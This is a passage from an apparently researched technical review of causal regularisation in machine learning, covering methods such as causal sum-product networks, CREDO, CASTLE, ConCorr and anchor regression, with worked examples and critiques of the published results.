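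One of the test problems, EARTHQUAKE, makes a convenient example. A burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone the owner when they hear it. If the alarm rings, John calls with probability 0.9 and Mary with probability 0.7. If it does not, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01. Suppose that it rings 30% of the time. A small sum-product network for the two calls is then

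P(J, M) = 0.3 · P₁(J) · P₁(M) + 0.7 · P₂(J) · P₂(M)

where P₁ applies when the alarm rings and P₂ when it is silent. The probability that both neighbours call is 0.3·0.9·0.7 + 0.7·0.05·0.01, or about 0.19. To get the probability that John calls, regardless of Mary, one replaces both of Mary's factors with 1, which gives 0.305. Each of these queries takes a single pass through the network, so the time needed grows only in proportion to the network's size.

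A sum-product network with fixed weights represents one distribution, but each intervention produces a different one. In *Interventional Sum-Product Networks*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) solved this by using a neural network to compute the weights. Its input is the causal graph after the intervention, written as a table of zeros and ones that records which variables have arrows between them. For example, a hard intervention on the alarm deletes the arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, so the table changes and the neural network outputs new weights. Willig and colleagues added the observed features to this input and called the result a causal sum-product network.

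### Building and training the scorer

Willig and colleagues divide the variables into features and targets. The sum-product network covers only the targets, and an algorithm builds its structure by randomly splitting the set of targets into two halves, then splitting each half again if it contains more than one variable. Each leaf holds four Gaussian distributions. The neural network that sets the parameters has two outputs, one for the leaves and one for the weights of the sum nodes.

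Willig and colleagues train the scorer on 100,000 samples without an intervention and another 100,000 for each feature they intervene on. Each intervention replaces the feature's mechanism with a uniform random choice. EARTHQUAKE has three features, so this makes 400,000 samples, three-quarters of them interventional. Such a large share is easy to obtain because the data are simulated. The scorer learns by maximising the log-likelihood of these samples.

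When the predictive model is a neural network, gradients can flow back to it through the scorer. Willig and colleagues train it either on the causal loss alone or on a combination,

combined loss = standard loss + α · causal loss

where the standard loss is cross-entropy or mean squared error. Since a good prediction has a high probability, the causal term must have a minus sign if training minimises the sum.

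### The three-variable example

If the causal term is the negative logarithm of the probability density, we can work out what an ideal scorer would do in the system X1 → Y → X2. Given the features, Y has mean 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 and variance 0.5 without an intervention. When X2 is set at random, Y has mean X1 and variance 1. For Gaussian variables, the causal term is the squared distance between the prediction and the mean, divided by twice the variance, plus a constant.

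A predictive model that also receives the intervention label learns the correct mean in both cases from squared error alone, so the causal loss adds nothing here except perhaps faster learning from small samples. If the model doesn't receive the label, the causal loss makes it slightly worse under interventions. The loss divides by the variance, so errors in normal operation count twice as much as errors under the intervention, which pushes the model towards X2.

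A variation would work better. The scorer could treat every example as if somebody had set X2 at random, even when nobody had. It would then pull all predictions towards X1, and a linear model trained with squared error on observational data alone would have the weights

b1 = (1 + α) / (2 + α) and b2 = 1 / (2 + α)

| Training | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error, observational | Error, X2 at random |
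|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, half the data interventional | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| Causal loss, half the data interventional | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| Variation with α = 2, observational data | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Variation with α = 8, observational data | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

Willig and colleagues do not test this variation. They score each example under the intervention that actually applied to it.

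### The Causal Decision Score

Decision trees have no gradients, so Willig and colleagues change the rule for choosing a split instead. In place of the Gini index, they use what they call the Causal Decision Score. For each possible question, the algorithm divides the samples into two groups, predicts the most probable class in each, and averages the scorer's probabilities for these predictions:

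D = (1/N) · Σ P(cₙ | xₙ, do(zₙ))

It then picks the question with the highest D, so the search is still greedy. A question can be about a feature's value or whether a particular arrow is present in the graph, so the tree can behave differently under different interventions.

Unlike the Gini index, the score does not improve when a split makes a group purer without changing any prediction. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are positive, and a split produces one group with 18 positives out of 20 and another with 42 out of 80. Both groups still have a positive majority, so no prediction changes and D stays the same. The Gini index improves because the first group is much purer than the original 100 cases, which may help later splits.

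### Results for neural networks

Besides EARTHQUAKE, the test problems are ASIA, CANCER and Causal Health Classification. ASIA and CANCER are small networks about lung disease in which the targets are an X-ray result and breathlessness. Willig and colleagues built Causal Health Classification, in which a person's age, nutrition, health and mobility determine which of three diagnoses they get. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs, in per cent.

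| Dataset | Scorer used as predictor | Standard loss | Causal loss alone | Combined loss | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Health Classification | 80.19 | 79.92 | 78.17 | 80.13 | 0.01 |
| ASIA | 83.97 | 82.90 | 84.72 | 84.72 | 0.02 |
| CANCER | 56.34 | 56.34 | 52.61 | 56.33 | 0.001 |
| EARTHQUAKE | 85.13 | 85.13 | 74.88 | 85.13 | 0.001 |

On its own, the causal loss did worse than the baselines on three of the four datasets, by ten percentage points on EARTHQUAKE. Willig and colleagues nevertheless describe it as comparable to the baselines, and better on ASIA.

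The size of the drop in accuracy suggests that the networks trained with the causal loss learned only one of the two targets. With the textbook probabilities for EARTHQUAKE, the alarm rings in about 29% of the pooled samples. The best strategy is to predict that both neighbours call if it rings and that neither calls otherwise. This gets both targets right 85.2% of the time, so the network with the standard loss had already reached the ceiling. A model that predicts a call from John when the alarm rings, but never one from Mary, is right 74.9% of the time, almost exactly the figure for the causal loss. The same calculation for CANCER gives a ceiling of 56.3%, and 52.6% for a model that handles the X-ray correctly but never predicts breathlessness.

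There are at least two possible reasons. The learning curves show that networks trained with the causal loss converge more slowly, so 80 passes through the data may not have been enough. The scorer also represents yes-or-no targets with narrow Gaussian peaks, and following the gradient can lead to the nearest peak even when another is higher.

The gain on ASIA is harder to interpret. The published accuracies are higher than ASIA's textbook probabilities allow, so Willig and colleagues probably used a different version. But four of their models reached 84.72%, which suggests that this is the highest accuracy possible and that the network with the standard loss fell 1.8 points short of it.

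The combined loss never did noticeably worse than the standard loss, and Willig and colleagues conclude that adding the causal term does not degrade performance. However, they tried several values of α between 0.001 and 100 and reported only the one with the best accuracy. For CANCER and EARTHQUAKE this was the smallest value, which makes the combined loss almost the same as the standard loss. At large values the causal term dominates, so the results should be closer to those in the column for the causal loss alone.

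### Results for decision trees

The trees seem to show a much larger benefit.

| Dataset | Gini index, the researchers' code | Causal Decision Score | Gini index, scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | 44.56 | 84.72 | 84.72 |
| CANCER | 48.72 | 56.34 | 56.34 |
| EARTHQUAKE | 74.52 | 85.13 | 85.13 |

Trees from scikit-learn, a widely used software library, also split by the Gini index, and they matched the causal trees on all three datasets. The gap between the first two columns must therefore come mostly from the researchers' own implementation, not from the Gini index. On CANCER, that implementation did no better than always predicting a clear X-ray and no breathlessness, which would be right 48.8% of the time.

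Willig and colleagues attribute scikit-learn's better result to extra steps such as pruning. But pruning makes trees smaller, and they show that scikit-learn's tree on ASIA was much larger than the causal one. The causal tree's small size is the most interesting result here because small trees are easier to read. To confirm the difference in size, one would have to prune the scikit-learn tree as far as possible without losing accuracy and then compare the two.

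### Baselines that already had the causal information

Willig and colleagues trained the standard-loss networks on the same mixture of observational and interventional samples and gave them the altered causal graph as an input. These networks in effect had the intervention label during both training and use, so they were not purely associational models. The comparison therefore tests two ways of learning from the same causal information, and cannot show that the causal loss makes an associational model interventional.

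The choice of targets also makes the task easy. In all four problems, the features include every direct cause of the targets and no effect of a target, so the failure in the three-variable example cannot occur. A harder test would include an effect of a target, such as X2, among the features, or withhold some interventions from the training data.

Willig and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a complete structural causal model, which people seldom have for real data. Someone who has one can simulate as much interventional data as they like and train on it directly, as the baselines did. They can also make predictions with the scorer itself, which was at least as accurate as the network trained with the combined loss on every dataset except ASIA. The causal loss could still help produce a small tree, or give limited weight to a causal model that is only partly trusted. Willig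 and colleagues suggest the second use, but all their experiments use the correct causal model.

### Methods that need only the graph

*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) uses a related kind of network but requires only the causal graph, and estimates the probabilities from data. The system first predicts human-readable attributes of an input, such as the digits in two images, and then a class, such as the sum of the digits. If an expert corrects an attribute, a circuit built from the graph computes what the correction implies for the attributes that depend on it. The system raises the neural network's estimate to the power 1 − α and the circuit's estimate to the power α, multiplies the two, and rescales the result. It therefore uses causal knowledge when making a prediction, whereas the Causal Loss uses it only in training.

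On ordinary test data, including ASIA, Chen and Zhao's system did about as well as five other methods. It helped more when the neural network was unreliable. Rotating the digit images by 180 degrees cut the accuracy on attributes from over 92% to below 20%, and after one correction the system beat the next-best method by 23%. But Chen and Zhao assume that no attribute is an effect of the class, which again rules out the three-variable example. An expert's correction also reveals an attribute's true value without changing anything in the world, so it is closer to an observation than to an intervention.

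Another approach, interchange intervention training, intervenes on the neural network itself. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to patients with type 1 diabetes. The researcher assigns parts of the network to variables in a causal model, swaps the values of those parts between two inputs, and penalises the network if its output differs from what the causal model gives after the same swap. If this penalty reaches zero, the causal model is a correct simplified description of how the network computes its output, but it may still be wrong about the patients.

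### Matching learned effects to expert knowledge

Often an expert cannot draw the whole graph but does know something about a few features. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, introduced a penalty for this situation, called CREDO. The expert specifies the shape of a feature's effect on the target, for example that it is zero, always increasing or U-shaped. If g is a function with this shape and f is the network, the penalty is

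average over the examples of max(0, Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ − gᵢ′(xᵢ)| − ε)

where the sum covers the features that the expert has described and ε is a tolerance. The penalty compares slopes, so the expert does not have to give absolute values. If the exact function is unknown, Kancheti and colleagues choose a simple formula with the right shape and set its parameters by accuracy on validation data.

Kancheti and colleagues distinguish direct effects from total effects. Owning a dog may lower a person's weight only because the owner walks more, in which case its total effect is negative and its direct effect is zero. The formula above covers direct effects. Total effects also require knowing which features lie between the cause and the outcome and how they respond, so when the graph is unknown, they use only direct effects.

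In the three-variable example, an expert could specify that X2 has no effect on Y. With squared error, a penalty weight of λ and no tolerance, the weight on X2 becomes

b2 = (2 − λ) / 4

until λ reaches 2, and zero after that. X1 gets the rest, 1 − b2. A penalty of moderate size therefore produces exactly the causal predictor, with no interventional data at all, because the expert has supplied the missing information. If the expert is wrong and the arrows run the other way, the same penalty produces the model whose error rises to 3.0 when somebody sets X1 at random. Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert is right.

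In their experiments, the penalty brought the learned effects much closer to the specified ones but slightly reduced accuracy. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, they specified that race should have no direct effect. The error in the learned effect of being African American fell from 0.055 to 0.016, and accuracy fell from 67.90% to 67.09%. On Boston house prices, accuracy fell further, from 88.2% to 85.3%.

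They also tested the models after adding random noise to the features. On a car fuel-economy dataset, CREDO did slightly worse than ordinary training when there was a little noise (84.80% against 86.07%) and much better when there was a lot (79.74% against 68.35%). On another dataset, it led by less than two points at every noise level. These results are only indirect evidence about interventions on causes, because adding noise to a car's recorded weight does not change how much fuel it uses, while making the car heavier does.

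For the pneumonia model, an expert could specify that asthma never lowers the risk. But the penalty acts during training and constrains only the slope for asthma, so it has the same weakness as dropping the feature and retraining.

### CASTLE: learning a graph during training

CASTLE requires no causal knowledge from the user. Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar (2020), in *CASTLE*, train a network to predict every variable from the others, not only the target, and penalise it if the dependencies form a loop. The loss is

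error on Y + λ · (error on all variables + loop penalty + β · size of the input weights)

The loop penalty comes from earlier work on learning causal graphs. With d features, it is (trace(exp(M∘M)) − d − 1)², where each entry of M measures how strongly one variable depends on another, and M∘M squares every entry. The trace adds up all the loops in the graph. If two variables depend on each other with strengths a and b, the penalty is (2·cosh(a·b) − 2)², which is zero only if at least one link is missing.

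A graph without loops need not be the true causal graph. Kyono and colleagues rescale all continuous variables to have variance 1, and after this step the linear version of CASTLE has these options in the three-variable example, ignoring the term for the size of the weights:

| Learned graph | Features used for Y | Error on Y | Error on all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → Y → X2 (the true graph) | X1 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
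| X2 → Y → X1 | X2 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| X1 → X2, and both → Y | X1 and X2 | 0.25 | 1.92 |

CASTLE minimises the third column plus λ times the fourth, and no value of λ leads to the causal predictor. If λ is below 1, the last row has the lowest total and the model is the same as least squares. If λ is above 1, the second row has the lowest total and the model uses X2 alone. In the original units, the error of that model rises from 0.67 to 3.33 when somebody sets X2 at random with its old variance.

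This does not contradict the stated aim of Kyono and colleagues, which is better predictions on new data from the same distribution. They note that CASTLE will favour an effect of the target over its causes if the effect predicts the target much better. Their theoretical bound also implies that the loop penalty stops mattering as the training set grows, whereas the failure under interventions persists with any amount of observational data.

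CASTLE did well by its own standard. In the main comparison on real data, it had a better average result than common regularisers such as dropout on 11 of 12 tasks, though some margins were tiny (0.326 against 0.327 in one case). On simulated data with 500 training examples, its squared error was 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for the other methods.

### CASTLE under a distribution shift

*Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) tested CASTLE on data that change between training and testing. In the simulated data, the target has two causes and a stable effect, called the "proxy" feature. A fourth feature, called "spurious", predicts the target in training but is pure noise in the test data. The paper measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

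| Model | F1, training data | F1, test data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on the estimated causes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CASTLE | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Neural network with Adaptive-CaRe | 0.89 | 0.81 |

CASTLE had the lowest test score of the eight models compared. But it also scored far below the plain network on the training data, so it did poorly here more from underfitting than from relying on the spurious feature.

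Adaptive-CaRe is Bhasker and colleagues' own penalty. An algorithm that allows for hidden common causes first estimates which features are likely to cause the target or share a hidden cause with it. For every other feature, the penalty adds the average size of xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ, a measure of how much the feature contributes to the prediction. The penalty reduced the network's reliance on the spurious feature and narrowed the gap between training and test scores, but the test score was no higher than the plain network's. On a simulated patient-monitoring problem, F1 was 0.56 with a strong penalty, 0.67 with a penalty a hundred times weaker, and 0.70 with ordinary regularisation.

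In the simulated data, the sign of the proxy alone classifies about 98% of cases correctly, much better than any of these models did. The proxy averages +2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1, in both training and test data. Adaptive-CaRe suppressed it along with the spurious feature because neither causes the target. The two features have exactly the same relationship to the target in the training data, so telling them apart requires data from a second setting where only one of them changes.

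## Ridge and lasso tuned against hidden confounding

The penalties in the previous section rely on an expert's knowledge, a causal graph or an estimate of one. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, asked what one can do with a single observational data set and two penalties that most statistics packages already include. Statisticians use these penalties to stop a model from fitting the accidents of a small sample. Janzing argued that, under strong assumptions, they also reduce the error from hidden confounders, even with unlimited data. (Kania and Wit later used the name "causal regularisation" for a different method, which compares environments.)

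For a linear model with weights b₁ to b_d, ridge regression minimises

average squared error + λ · Σ bⱼ²

and the lasso minimises

average squared error + λ · Σ |bⱼ|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge pulls all the weights towards zero but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. The lasso does set some to zero, which removes those features from the model.

### Confounding as a kind of sampling noise

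Janzing's model is

Y = a·X + E

where X is a list of d features, a holds their causal weights and E is everything else that affects Y. The target does not affect the features. Least squares then gives

estimated weights = a + C⁻¹ · cov(X, E)

where C is the covariance matrix of the features. The last term is the error, and it can come from a small sample or from a confounder.

Suppose first that E is unrelated to X. Their covariance in a sample of n examples will still vary randomly around zero, with covariance matrix (σ²/n)·C, where σ² is the variance of E.

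Now suppose the sample is unlimited but X and Y have hidden common causes. In Janzing's model, ℓ independent hidden sources, each with variance 1, mix to produce the features and also affect Y directly with weights c₁ to c_ℓ. If these weights are drawn independently with mean zero and variance s², then cov(X, E) again varies randomly around zero, this time with covariance matrix s²·C.

The two results are the same except that s² replaces σ²/n. Ridge and lasso use only the covariances, so a penalty that reduces one error also reduces the other. For example, if σ² is 25 and s² is 0.25, confounding causes as much error as sampling noise does with 100 examples. Collecting a million examples would remove the sampling noise but not the confounding.

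The crucial assumption is that the weights c are drawn at random, so the confounder's influence has no tendency to line up with the causal weights or with the way the features vary. Janzing calls the model highly idealised and asks readers not to quote his conclusion without its assumptions.

We can see why a generic direction matters from the lengths of the vectors. With many features, two random directions are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the least-squares weights is then about the squared length of the true weights plus that of the error, so the least-squares weights are too long and shrinking them helps. Janzing measures the strength of confounding by

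β = |error|² / (|error|² + |a|²)

which is 0 without confounding and 1 if the features have no effect at all. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, ridge divides every weight by 1 + λ, and a little algebra gives the best penalty as λ = β/(1 − β). For β = 0.5, this is λ = 1, which halves the squared error in the weights. The weights still point in the wrong direction, because in this case ridge changes only their length.

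### Choosing the penalty

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they fit the model to part of the data and measure its error on the rest, then keep the λ with the lowest error. But the held-out examples are confounded in the same way as the training examples, so a model that relies on the confounding predicts them well. Janzing points out that with unlimited data, cross-validation would choose λ = 0. Choosing a λ that counters confounding would require held-out data in which the confounder has a different influence, which means data from other environments.

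Janzing instead estimates β from the observational data, using a method from Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*. The method looks at combinations of features that vary little. In the formula for least squares, multiplying by C⁻¹ amplifies the error in these directions, whereas generic causal weights are equally large in all directions. If the causal weights have variance t², the expected squared weight in a direction where the features have variance v is

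t² + s²/v

Suppose v is 1 in half the directions and 0.1 in the other half. Without confounding, the squared weights are about the same in both halves. With only confounding, they are ten times as large in the low-variance half, and if s² equals t², they are 5.5 times as large. The method finds the ratio of s² to t² that makes the observed pattern most likely and calculates β from it. One data set is enough if it has many features, because each direction adds some evidence.

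If the features vary equally in all directions, the method has no pattern to find, so rescaling uncorrelated features to variance 1 would destroy the information it needs. Yet when the features have different units, there is no other obvious scale, and Janzing leaves the choice to the user. Like confounding, overfitting inflates the weights in low-variance directions, so the method cannot distinguish the two.

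Janzing's algorithm, ConCorr, uses the estimate of β to work out how long the true weight vector should be:

|a|² ≈ (1 − β) · |least-squares weights|²

It then adjusts λ until the ridge or lasso weights have this length. The resulting λ is not quite the best choice. In the uncorrelated case above with β = 0.5, it is 0.41, which removes 41% of the squared error, while the best value, λ = 1, removes 50%.

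The estimate of β also needs many more examples than features. *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues, 2022) proved that the estimate generally stays wrong if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. One cause is that a sample makes the low-variance directions look even less variable than they are. For Gaussian data with d features and n examples, this inflates the average of 1/v by a factor of about 1/(1 − d/n). With 30 features, that factor is 1.03 for 1,000 examples and 2.5 for 50. The paper derives a corrected estimator and notes that assuming generic directions makes it possible to estimate overall quantities such as β, but not the individual causal weights.

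### Simulated and real data

Janzing first tested ConCorr on simulated data with 30 features, 30 hidden sources and 1,000 examples, varying the strengths of the causal effect, the confounding and the noise at random. He scored each set of weights b by

|b − a|² / (|b − a|² + |a|²)

which is 0 for the true weights and 0.5 if all the weights are zero. A run was a success if the score was at least 0.05 below both 0.5 and the score of least squares, and a failure if it was at least 0.05 above either of them.

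| Method | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, ConCorr | 69% | 8% |
| Lasso, ConCorr | 55% | 13% |
| Ridge, cross-validation | 8% | 56% |
| Lasso, cross-validation | 15% | 54% |

Cross-validation has a high failure rate partly because it stays close to least squares, and this rule counts that as a failure whenever least squares itself scores well above 0.5. Janzing also ran the software's cross-validation for more iterations than the default, because the default settings stopped early and produced a stronger penalty. Without confounding and with only 50 examples, the two approaches did about equally well (ridge succeeded 63% of the time with ConCorr and 65% with cross-validation). With confounding and a small sample, the cross-validated lasso was about as good as ConCorr.

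Real data with known confounding are rare, so Janzing and Schölkopf built a device that produces them. A laptop screen shows a webcam image of three by three pixels, and a light sensor in front of the screen measures its brightness. A random voltage acts as a confounder by controlling two lamps, one shining into the webcam and the other onto the sensor. Because they recorded the voltage, they could estimate the true weights of the pixels by including it in the regression and create confounding by leaving it out.

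ConCorr clearly improved on cross-validation in three of the 12 data sets from this device and was not worse in any. In three others there was nothing to improve. In *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis* (2017), Janzing and Schölkopf had already found that their earlier estimator seemed to underestimate the confounding in this device. They thought this happened because the true pixel weights did not point in a generic direction, which partly hid the confounder's effect, and they expected the same in many other applications.

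The other real data set relates 11 measured ingredients of red wine to taste scores. Alcohol has the largest weight and correlates with several other ingredients, so leaving it out creates confounding, provided that the correlations come from common causes and that the full regression is unconfounded. Without alcohol, least squares and cross-validation scored about 0.8, while ConCorr scored 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with the lasso. Both are large improvements, but the ridge result is only slightly better than the 0.5 from setting all the weights to zero.

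A later test on the optical device was less favourable. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, report average scores of 0.821 for Janzing's lasso, 0.823 for his ridge and 0.827 for ordinary training. These differences are negligible relative to the standard errors of about 0.08. The test was not an exact repeat of Janzing's experiment, because it fitted polynomials of the pixel values instead of the plain values, but it suggests that his improvement is sensitive to details of the set-up.

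### A bound on the interventional loss

Janzing also extended the analogy to non-linear models. Learning theory gives upper bounds on the error on new data, in terms of the error on the sample plus a term for how rich the class of models is. He derived a similar bound in which the interventional loss replaces the error on new data and the observational loss replaces the error on the sample. The interventional loss is the average squared error when somebody sets X to values drawn at random from its usual distribution.

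The hidden sources Z may now influence X in any way, but their direct effect on Y must still be linear, with weights c. Let f(x) be the model's prediction and g(x) the part of Y that X really produces. Then

interventional loss − observational loss = 2 · cov(f(X) − g(X), Z) · c

(Janzing's preprint leaves out the 2, which comes from expanding the square.) The covariance is a vector with one entry for each of the ℓ sources. If c points in a random direction and ℓ is large, the two vectors are probably almost perpendicular, so the gap is small for any one model f.

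Training picks f from a whole class of models, however, and could pick one for which the gap is large. To allow for this, Janzing defines the correlation dimension D of a class. Each model in the class has its own list of covariances with the sources, and D is the number of independent directions that these lists span. For linear models, D is at most the number of features. With the missing 2 restored, the bound is

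interventional loss ≤ observational loss + 2B · √(V · k · (D + 1)/ℓ)

Here B is the largest root-mean-square difference between f(X) and g(X), V is the variance that the confounder adds to Y directly, and k is any number above 1. The bound holds for all models in the class at once, except with probability at most exp((D + 1)(1 − k + ln k)/2).

For a linear model with 30 features and k = 2, this probability is below 1%. Even without the assumption about directions, the gap cannot exceed 2B·√V. The bound lowers this limit by 92% with 10,000 hidden sources, but not at all with 30, the number in Janzing's simulations. Nobody can observe ℓ, D or B in practice, and Janzing expects the result to offer qualitative insight, not usable numbers.

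The bound also supports ridge less than one might expect, because shrinking a linear model's weights does not change the directions they can span and so leaves D the same. Restricting the model in advance to a few features does lower D. A flexible neural network may have a D as large as the number of sources, in which case the bound gives no guarantee.

### How strong the best penalty is

Janzing conjectured that causal learning generally needs a stronger penalty than prediction does. In *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022), Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues worked out when this is true for ridge regression. They used almost the same confounded model, with uncorrelated features of equal variance, and let the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion.

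The answer depends on their own measure of confounding,

ζ = (error · least-squares weights) / |least-squares weights|²

where the dot is the inner product of the two vectors. It measures how much of the least-squares weights comes from confounding. When the error is perpendicular to the true weights, ζ equals Janzing's β and lies between 0 and 1. In general it can be any number.

If ζ is positive, the best penalty for causal learning is stronger than the best one for prediction, as Janzing conjectured. As the number of examples per feature increases, the best penalty for prediction falls to zero, whereas the one for causal learning approaches

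λ = ζ/(1 − ζ)

This is 0.25 for ζ = 0.2 and 4 for ζ = 0.8. It is infinite for ζ ≥ 1, so the best ridge model has every weight equal to zero.

If ζ is negative, the best penalty is weaker than for prediction and can even be below zero, which makes the weights larger in magnitude. This could easily happen in medicine, where doctors often give a drug to the sickest patients, so the drug looks less effective in the records than it is. If the drug's true weight is −1 and least squares gives −0.5, then ζ = −1 and the formula gives λ = −0.5, which doubles the estimate to its correct value. Any positive penalty would move the estimate further from the truth. ConCorr cannot detect this case because its estimate of β is never negative.

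Vankadara and colleagues also studied models that fit the training data perfectly, as many large neural networks do. Such models can predict well on new data from the same distribution. But in their linear model, the perfect fit with the smallest weights can beat always predicting zero under interventions only if ζ is below 0.5. If ζ is positive, some ridge penalty improves on this fit.

### The three-variable example

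In the chain X1 → Y → X2, the misleading feature is an effect of the target. Janzing's model excludes this case, so ridge has no particular reason to help, and the calculation confirms that it hardly does. The weights with penalty λ are

b1 = (1 + λ) / (λ² + 4λ + 2) and b2 = (1 + 2λ) / (λ² + 4λ + 2)

The last column again assumes that somebody sets X2 at random with its old variance of 3.

| Penalty | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error, observational | Error, X2 at random |
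|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 2.06 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| Ridge, λ = 8 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.25 | 1.92 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.31 |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

With λ = 1, ridge reduces the weight on X1 by 43% and the weight on X2 by 14%, because X1 varies less. The error under the intervention therefore rises slightly. The best ridge penalty, about 8, still gives an error of 1.92, compared with 1.0 for the causal predictor and 2.0 for always guessing zero.

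The lasso does worse. It leaves the weight on X2 at 0.5 until it has removed X1, the cause. Rescaling both features to variance 1 helps a little, but the best error is then 1.93, and the lasso still drops X1 before X2.

A penalty that shortens the weights fails here because the least-squares weights are already too short. The true weights are (1, 0), with a squared length of 1, while the least-squares weights are (0.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5. Shortening them further cannot bring them close to the true weights.

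### Data augmentation as a penalty on chosen features

Akbar and colleagues studied data augmentation, another common guard against overfitting. It trains the model on inputs altered in ways that should not affect the outcome, such as a rotated photograph of a cat, and keeps the original labels. If the outcome does not depend on the change, the altered data have the same distribution as data from a system where X was changed in this way by intervention. Augmentation can therefore imitate a mild intervention without an experiment.

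In the three-variable example, Y does not depend on X2, so we can add random noise of variance v to X2 and leave Y as it is. For a linear model, this increases the expected squared error by v·b2², where b2 is the weight on X2. The noise therefore acts as a ridge penalty on b2 alone, and it gives the same weights as the untested variation on the Causal Loss, with v in place of α. With v = 8, the error under the intervention is 1.04, far below what ordinary ridge can achieve. Adding the same noise to both features would give ordinary ridge again, but X1 influences Y, so this would break the rule that the change must not affect the outcome.

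The improvement comes from knowing which feature to disturb. If the causal arrows ran the other way, the same augmentation would make the model rely on the wrong feature, as CREDO does when the expert is mistaken.

Akbar and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, augmentation that leaves the outcome unchanged never makes the estimated causal effect worse than ordinary training does, and improves it only if the noise disturbs the features in directions that carry spurious information. Their theorem covers hidden confounders as well as features that are effects of the target. They also propose a stronger version, which uses the recorded noise to give more weight to the variation that the augmentation created. In the linear case, this is equivalent to multiplying the noise variance by 1 + 1/α, where the user chooses α.

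In their main simulations, both versions came closer to the true effect than ordinary training. However, these tests favoured both versions because the augmentation covered all 31 directions in which the 32 features had no effect on the outcome. Anyone who knows those directions already knows the true weights except for their overall size and sign. The results were similar in further simulations that used each direction with a probability of only two-thirds.

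On the optical device, they compared several augmentations, using the same kind of score as Janzing.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.827 |
| Janzing's ridge | 0.823 |
| Random noise on the pixels | 0.707 |
| Rotating and flipping the image | 0.617 |
| Shuffling the pixels | 0.513 |
| All augmentations together | 0.513 |

The stronger version reached 0.509 with all the augmentations together. But a model that gives the image no effect on the sensor would score 0.5 on every data set, and no method in the comparison averaged better than that. So we can't tell from the averages whether augmentation moved the models towards the true effect or mostly shrank their predictions. Adding random noise to the pixels also doesn't strictly leave the outcome unchanged, since a brighter pixel sends more light to the sensor.

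Akbar and colleagues accept that the assumption may hold only approximately in practice. They advise anyone who doesn't know which features are spurious to apply every augmentation that leaves the outcome unchanged, in the hope that some will disturb the spurious features.

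## Penalties on differences between environments in linear models and boosted trees

Data augmentation works in the three-variable example because the user already knows that Y does not depend on X2. When the training data come from several environments, differences between them can sometimes replace this knowledge. If something has disturbed X2 in one environment, a model that relies on X2 will make different errors there, and a penalty on that difference can discourage the model from relying on X2. The user then only has to know which environment each training example came from. How well this works depends on which difference the penalty measures and what kind of intervention caused it.

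### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, penalises differences in the average error. An anchor is a recorded variable that may influence the system but that nothing in the system influences, such as the hospital or the year. If the anchor is an environment label and all variables have mean zero over the pooled data, the method minimises

average squared error + (γ − 1) · Σ (share of examples in e) · (mean residual in e)²

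where the sum runs over the environments e and the residual is the target minus the prediction. For a numerical anchor, the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor predicts takes the place of the mean residual.

The weight γ moves the model between three familiar methods. At γ = 1 the penalty vanishes, which leaves ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 the loss ignores differences between the environment means, as if each environment had its own intercept. As γ grows, the penalty pushes the mean residual in every environment towards zero, and the limit is instrumental variables regression, which econometricians use to estimate causal effects from variables that affect the target only through the features. For any γ, one can fit the model by adding (√γ − 1) times each variable's environment mean to its values in that environment and then running least squares.

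An example from the paper shows what γ controls. A hidden variable H affects both the feature and the target:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

Here H and both noises have variance 1, and the anchor A is +1 in half the data and −1 in the other half. Suppose a shift v replaces A in future data. If the model's weight on X is b, the residual contains the term (1 − b)·v, so the error is (1 − b)²·v² plus a part that does not depend on v. In the training data v² is 1, and the squared mean residual in each half is (1 − b)². Multiplying this by γ gives the part of the error that depends on v when v² = γ, so the loss equals the worst error over all shifts of size up to √γ.

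The errors follow from the same formula.

| Method | Weight on X | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Causal weight (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

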